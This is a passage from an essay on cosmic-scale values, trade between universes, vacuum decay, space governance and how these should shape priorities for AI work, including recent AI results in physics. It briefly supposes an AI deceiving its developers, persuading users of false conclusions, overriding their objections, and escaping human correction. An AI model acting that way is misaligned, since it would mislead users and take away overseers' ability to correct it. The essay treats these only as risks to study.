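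*Universes can specialize* (2026) considers trade between universes that all exist. Their inhabitants can't communicate, but with advanced technology they could simulate one another and cooperate with those who would cooperate in return. Each universe would produce whatever it is best suited to make for everyone's values. The post also lists bargains that people might have made before knowing their position and might still honour afterwards. One of these gives a person more power in futures where more is at stake by that person's values.

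This version needs much stronger assumptions than Dai's parliament, which requires only one person's uncertainty. One commenter asked how anyone benefits from goods that can't be delivered. The post's author replied that the basic case depends on caring about what happens in other universes. Another commenter asked what reason there is to believe that those universes exist, and was given none. If the trade did work, total-view delegates would value a small universe more than the example above assumes, because they could trade its resources for what they want elsewhere.

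Dai returned to his puzzle in March 2026, during a forum discussion of Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵⁸ lives. He said bad news often makes him relieved that we don't live in a much richer universe, and then makes him wonder what is happening in the richer ones. Another participant accepted that a large number alone doesn't settle what to do, but thought the expected stakes were still high. A third suggested that a small universe with simple laws might be better for trade than a larger one with complicated laws.

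### Reaching richer universes

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai (2018) argues that people who reject the bargain but care about total value should look for ways to affect universes with far more resources than ours. He starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If so, some universes with vast resources probably contain simulations of ours, and our descendants might escape from some of those simulations. They might exploit a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might let them out from kindness or a wish for company.

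Our decisions might influence other universes even if no one there simulates us. Some universes might contain halting oracles, devices that can tell whether any program will ever stop. If someone there asks an oracle a question whose answer depends on our decisions, those decisions affect what happens there. Superintelligent beings might also work out our decisions by reasoning about us. Dai suggests that a superintelligence descended from us could devote part of our universe's resources to finding such connections and deciding how to use them.

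The possible gain is so large that even a tiny chance of it would dominate an expected-value calculation. Suppose a richer universe allows 10¹⁵⁰ operations, and our descendants have a one-in-a-billion chance of directing a billionth of them. The expected gain is 10¹³² operations, a trillion times as many as our universe allows.

This looks like Pascal's mugging, though Dai says he isn't sure whether it is. He says a solution to the mugging might also show that nobody should try to leave a simulation, but he doesn't think the two cases are similar enough to make this very likely. He isn't recommending the equivalent of paying the mugger. He wants civilization to reach a position where it can work out the right answer, which is why he cares about its competence in philosophy as AI advances.

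That reply is reasonable if the preparation takes few resources or is useful for other reasons. If it meant giving up something important today, the case for it would depend on the same tiny probabilities as the case for paying the mugger. Delay is also easier to justify here than with a mugger, who wants the money at once, because at Ord's rate we would lose almost nothing by spending a century on thought.

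The size of the gain also depends on how people divide their concern between universes. Some would give each universe a weight, perhaps based on how simple its laws are, with the weights adding up to 1. If ours has a weight of one in 1,000, all the others together can count for at most 999 times as much, however many operations they allow. This weighting acts like bounded utility and removes factors like a trillion.

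Both arguments reduce the importance of creating good lives in our own universe. The 2014 argument does this by giving fewer votes to the view that total value matters. In the example, that view's influence falls from 50% to zero, leaving only other views to give reasons to protect the far future. The 2018 argument keeps the view's votes the same but changes what its delegates want to use them for. They still need humanity to survive, because an extinct civilization can't influence anyone. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Beyond Astronomical Waste* therefore thought people should do basically the same things as in a finite universe, starting with keeping humanity alive.

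The possibility of reaching richer universes wouldn't necessarily undo the earlier bargain. If it made each percentage point of influence in the small universe worth a trillion instead of 1 to the total-view delegates, they would still value a point in the large universe 10¹⁸ times as much, so they would still have traded away their votes in ours.

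## What changes in priorities for AI

Suppose a donor accepts that unknown physics might make the future a million times more valuable. This may persuade them to fund work on AI instead of bednets, but it isn't enough to decide which work on AI to fund. To decide that, they need to know how much difference each option would make under each physical theory.

### Stakes and leverage

Let P(*T*) be the probability of theory *T*, V(*T*) the value of a good future if *T* is true, and Δ(*T*) the amount by which an act raises the chance of such a future. Summing over all theories,

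gain = Σ P(*T*) × V(*T*) × Δ(*T*).

Suppose the donor has 99% credence in known physics, under which a good future is worth 1, and 1% in new physics, under which it is worth a million. Act A raises the chance of a good future by one in a million under both theories. Act B does so only under the new physics. Their gains are

A: 0.99 × 1 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01000099

B: 0.01 × 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01.

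The possibility of new physics makes A about 10,000 times as valuable, but A is still better than B, by 0.01%. Changing the credence or the stakes can't make B the better option, because A does at least as much good as B under both theories. B is better only if it has more leverage than A under the new physics, though 0.01% more would be enough.

The table adds a version of B with twice the leverage and an act C that works only if known physics is right. The last column is for someone whose utility is bounded and reaches its maximum of 1 in both futures.

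| Act | Added chance, known physics | Added chance, new physics | Gain | Gain with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.010001 | 0.000001 |
| B | None | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 0.00000001 |
| B with double leverage | None | 2 in a million | 0.02 | 0.00000002 |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | None | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |

Without a ceiling, the stronger version of B ranks first, although it is 99% likely to be useless, like the machine built for Theory B. C ranks last, although it is 1,000 times as effective as A under the theory that is almost certainly true. With a ceiling, C ranks first and both versions of B rank last. The decision rule therefore matters much more for acts that depend on one theory than for a choice between two acts that each work equally well under every theory.

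### When unknown effects cancel

If there is new physics, an act may also have effects that nobody can foresee. Suppose A has such a side effect, equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a good future by one in 10,000. The side effect is 100 times as large as A's intended effect, but it averages zero, so the donor can ignore it. If the odds were 50.5 to 49.5 instead, it would average one in a million, which would either double A's gain or wipe out nearly all of it.

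To say that unknown effects cancel is therefore to claim that the evidence doesn't favour either side even slightly. This is reasonable when nobody can describe a mechanism, as in Ord and colleagues' example of the dropped pencil, but not when someone can.

Basic research in physics might reveal a new source of energy or a cheap means of total destruction. The date of discovery matters more for the weapon than for the energy source. At Ord's rate, people would lose almost nothing by finding the energy source a century late, but they might lose everything by finding the weapon a century early, before anyone could police its use. This is a reason not to hurry the research. However, people who don't know about a hazard may set it off by accident, so the balance depends on whether accidents or deliberate attacks are more likely.

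Extinction breaks the symmetry more clearly. It would stop people from using any physics they might have discovered, so preventing it has a positive expected effect if survivors would on balance use new physics well.

### Controlling AI

Research on keeping advanced AI under human control resembles act A. A training method that stops an AI from deceiving its developers should work equally well whether dark energy is constant or fading. Unknown physics may greatly raise the value of this research, but it would raise the value of other efforts to prevent extinction by about the same factor.

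A partial exception is a theory in which a small laboratory could cause vacuum decay. Keeping control of AI on Earth would then be worth less, because some later settlement might destroy everything anyway. If the chance of that were 90%, keeping control would be worth a tenth as much under that theory, unless the AI helped to prevent the destruction.

Critics argue that a narrow focus on control leaves too much unsolved. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* lists problems that would remain even if AI systems reliably did what their developers intended, including malevolent leaders, mass unemployment and moral error. *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* prioritises preventing autocracy, on the grounds that human labour would soon become worthless and power would concentrate.

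Suppose people are almost certain to keep control of AI, but only half the futures in which they do are good. Lowering the risk of losing control by one percentage point then raises the chance of a good future by half a point, while raising the share of those futures that are good from 50% to 51% adds nearly a full point. The critics may be right that this second kind of work deserves more money, but the case for it depends on politics and ethics, because new physics would multiply both gains equally.

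### Slowing AI or hastening it

The loss of galaxies during a delay hardly matters to the choice of whether to slow AI, because other dangers in that time could reduce the expected value of the future far more. Suppose that other catastrophes have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of ending civilization. Over five years, that chance is about 1 in 2,000, so a five-year slowdown would have to lower the risk from AI by more than about 0.05 percentage points to be worthwhile.

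A bigger cosmic endowment would not change that threshold, because it multiplies both losses. The loss of galaxies is a weaker argument against a slowdown than the chance that AI would help prevent the other catastrophes, or the risk that careful developers who slow down would lose their lead to careless ones. Bostrom's recent calculation of what is best for people alive today also favours speed in many cases.

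On the other side, *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* points out that people may need to solve many of the problems it lists before anyone builds superintelligence. It also objects to the usual answer of writing research agendas and funding people to follow them. If that objection is right, a slowdown helps only if people use the time for something better than more such research.

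### Keeping choices open

Physics gives a stronger reason to postpone decisions that depend on facts people could still learn. Take the 25% estimate that somebody could cause vacuum decay. Suppose that if they could, unrestricted settlement would lose everything, and that a restrictive system of government would prevent this but reduce the value of the future by 10%.

| Policy | Expected share of the possible value |
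|---|---|
| Allow unrestricted settlement now | 75% |
| Restrict settlement now | 90% |
| Find out first, then choose | 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 90% = 97.5% |

Learning the answer before choosing is worth 7.5 percentage points more than the better immediate choice. Waiting 1,000 years for the answer would mean losing 2 in every 10 million galaxies, so the wait would be worthwhile even if it had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an answer.

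Others may not wait, however. If somebody started unrestricted settlement in the meantime, the expected value would fall back to 75%. Waiting would still be better than immediate restrictions that were sure to hold, provided the chance of this happening was less than one in three. Reducing that chance requires someone with the power to stop a launch, and whoever has that power may not give it up once the answer is known, which could close off the choices that waiting was meant to keep open.

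*How to make the future better* suggests rules for space that are temporary or take effect only under stated conditions. For example, they might begin once an intelligence explosion (very rapid growth in AI abilities) is under way, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. An expiry date reduces the danger of permanent control only if the people enforcing the rule respect it.

### AI that can do philosophy

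In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai argues for looking beyond our own universe and recommends building AI with philosophical competence. He explains that philosophical mistakes about other universes would be unusually hard to notice. An engineer who miscalculates the strength of a bridge may see it fall, but nobody would see what they had lost by misjudging the value of other universes. People might overlook the possibility of influencing those universes, miscalculate the expected value of doing so, or not know how to value the strange beings and processes in them.

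Dai therefore wants AIs whose philosophical ability grows along with their other abilities, and which help correct users' philosophical errors instead of just deferring to users. Such AIs would be useful even under known physics, since people already disagree about bounded utility and small probabilities, and more useful if new physics raised unfamiliar questions. Unlike most work on AI, the proposal has a specific reason to be more valuable under new physics, although nobody has measured how much more.

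The main difficulty is that users couldn't easily tell whether an AI was correcting their reasoning or persuading them of something false. Suppose an AI convinced its users that fanaticism was true and that they should give up the known endowment for a one-in-a-trillion chance of escaping a simulation. No experiment could show them its argument was wrong before they acted on it. An AI that overrode their objections would also be harder to control. People could instead require the AI to explain its arguments and leave the decision to them, but this would protect them only as long as they could follow the arguments.

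A reviewer of Dai's post on LessWrong agreed that becoming philosophically competent may be one of humanity's most important goals, but thought that nobody with a present-day human brain should act mainly to affect other universes. This position is sensible even for someone who finds Dai's argument convincing, because if the argument is wrong, philosophical competence would still be useful, while resources spent on trying to reach another universe would probably be lost.

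### Rules for space before expansion begins

Stone has since proposed remedies for the danger he described, under the name of a "vulnerable universe". He argues that settlers make a galactic disaster inevitable only if they are powerful enough to cause one, numerous, and free to develop in different directions. Weakening any of these conditions would reduce the danger, and he considers several ways of doing so:

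- A limit on how much matter or energy each group may own could keep everyone below the amount needed to cause vacuum decay. Groups could evade it by combining their resources, and nobody knows whether the threshold is one star's energy or a galaxy's.
- Sending the same AI systems to every star could make the settlements behave predictably. A failure in the centre that sent out updates could then affect all of them.
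- Machines could gather resources from other stars while people stayed near home, perhaps in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. This works only if those machines are not independent agents themselves, and it gives up much of what people hope for from space.

Stone also gives a reason to be less alarmed. If advanced civilizations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, few of them may want to cause such a disaster. But one could still happen by accident, and even one civilization that did want to might be enough to cause it.

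Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* takes up an earlier suggestion that every ship sent to another star should carry a superintelligent AI to enforce the rules. The AI would mainly stop colonies from seizing others' resources. Distance makes prevention necessary, because a government on Earth might learn of a violation thousands of years too late to punish it. For vacuum decay, later punishment would be impossible. The plan depends on first solving how to control these AIs, since putting an unreliable one on every ship would spread the danger it was meant to prevent.

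The usual criticism is that rules written now won't last. Ezell, who studies space governance, accepts that specific regulations made before AI reaches human level probably won't matter much. He expects the values of the leading space powers, and parts of the framework in which they cooperate, to matter more. Stone concedes that any plan made today is very likely to be bad and that a well-aligned superintelligence would replace it. He considers work on AI alignment more tractable than planning for the galaxy.

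The test of gains shows how effective an early rule would have to be. Suppose there is a 25% probability that decay is possible, and an agreement made this decade has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it. The agreement would then save an expected 25 millionths of the future's value. Work that lowered the risk of losing control of AI by 0.01 percentage points would save about four times as much. If the agreement's chance of preventing decay were 1 in 1,000, it would save more than the AI work. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between these two estimates. Early rules could also prevent conflicts over space resources, which gives them some value even if decay is impossible.

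Few people are working on such rules. *How to make the future better* reports that the relevant parties don't seriously discuss proposals for governing space expansion, presumably because they think very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years is vanishingly unlikely. A little work may therefore achieve more here than in a crowded field.

### What AI has done in physics

Some of these choices depend on physics that AI may soon study better than people can. *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI* (Skuse, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had solved, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, a decade-old puzzle about jamming, the process by which loose particles lock into a rigid mass. In September, Anthropic used Claude for a nine-loop calculation in particle physics, in which each loop adds a finer correction to the prediction. *It Got to My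 Field* (4gravitons, 2026), a blog post by a former specialist, puts the cost at about $1,000. The method was already known, and another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

AI has also strengthened the mathematical foundations of existing theories. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the type of theory that describes every fundamental force except gravity, exists. Physicists already used the theory successfully, but nobody had shown that its full equations make sense by mathematicians' standards (4gravitons, 2026, *Yang-Mills Exists*). The proof therefore makes known physics more rigorous but reveals no new resources or dangers.

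A valid proof can still leave model uncertainty if people misunderstand what it proves. Checking OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists raised a question of interpretation that a computer couldn't answer. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

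In the OpenAI guest post *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes working with GPT-6 Astra on a way to define the Standard Model on a grid of points, without treating its forces as small corrections. This might eventually allow more reliable calculations, but it can't show whether the Standard Model remains correct at the energies that matter for vacuum decay.

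Two tests from late 2026 help show AI's current limits. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems, each of which would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. In several cases where it first seemed to have failed, the experts had made the mistake. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 56 research projects without specifying a method, and the agents had to plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. None of the 22 models passed more than 46 of 168 attempts (27%), and the main weaknesses were insufficient rigour and a lack of expert intuition.

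The difference fits Chandra and colleagues' explanation of why agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and chosen a good question. In their experience, agents asked for new problems focus on uninteresting details, and they are poor at switching to a more promising question when the first is too hard. These weaknesses may not last. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that leading models solved only about 60% of the problems in preliminary results presented in September, a month before the final paper.

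### Studying physics now or later

Better reasoning would help with some unknowns much more than with others. Kagan-Kans notes that physics, unlike mathematics, depends on experiments, and that its biggest questions are so open that nobody knows how quickly AI can help.

| Question | What reasoning could add | What people would need to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Do tiny black holes make vacuum decay likely? | It could resolve the conflicting calculations | Whether the Standard Model holds at far higher energies |
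| Is the Higgs field metastable? | It could relate the measured top-quark mass to the one in the equations | A more precise top-quark mass |
| Is dark energy changing? | It could find errors in existing analyses | More galaxies and supernovae |
| Does waiting for a colder universe allow more computation? | It could probably settle most of the question | How well real containers hold heat |
| Do laws exist that nobody has conceived? | It could propose candidates | Whether their predictions come true |

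If later AI would make a discovery anyway, making it ten years earlier only lets people use it ten years sooner. At Ord's rate, that is worth about 2 parts in a billion of the future's value. So even a discovery that would multiply the cosmic endowment gives little reason to study physics now, unless today's research makes the discovery possible at all or informs a choice that can't wait.

*Which questions can't we punt* argues more generally that people should usually leave a question to later AI if they can, and concentrate on the early part of the transition to advanced AI. It still recommends a quick first look at most questions, partly in case they can't wait after all.

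A critic might reply that nobody can be sure which subjects later AI will study. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it will do 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, making today's work worthless, and a 50% chance that it will do none. Today's work then keeps half its value, rather than a hundredth. The case for deferring work is strongest for questions that later AI is almost certain to study. Quantum gravity is probably one of these, because physicists want to understand it for its own sake. Whether later AI will study how easily somebody could cause vacuum decay is less clear, because few people work on that question and an AI developer might avoid it as dangerous.

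Experiments are harder to leave until later, because faster thinking doesn't make supernovae explode sooner, and a collider would still take time to build. But even the most reassuring value for the top-quark mass would leave most of the 25% estimate for vacuum decay in place. That measurement alone wouldn't justify building a collider, although physicists have other reasons to want one. A first look at vacuum decay, such as the survey of 20 physicists, costs far less and can identify the questions worth giving to AI.

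### Which choices could become irreversible first

Losing control of AI could come first, perhaps within years, and might be permanent if the system could prevent people from correcting it. A small group could also use AI they did control to take power permanently. Neither danger requires new physics, and either might leave people unable to decide anything else discussed here.

The first ships to other stars would probably leave later, though advanced AI could greatly shorten the interval. A recall message sent a year after launch would take 99 years to catch a ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light, and the settlers could ignore it. So any rule that depends on equipment aboard the ship, such as one enforced by Forethought's AI guards, must be in place before departure. Scientists don't need to know before then whether vacuum decay is possible, as long as the settlers carry a reliable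 way to receive and obey later restrictions.
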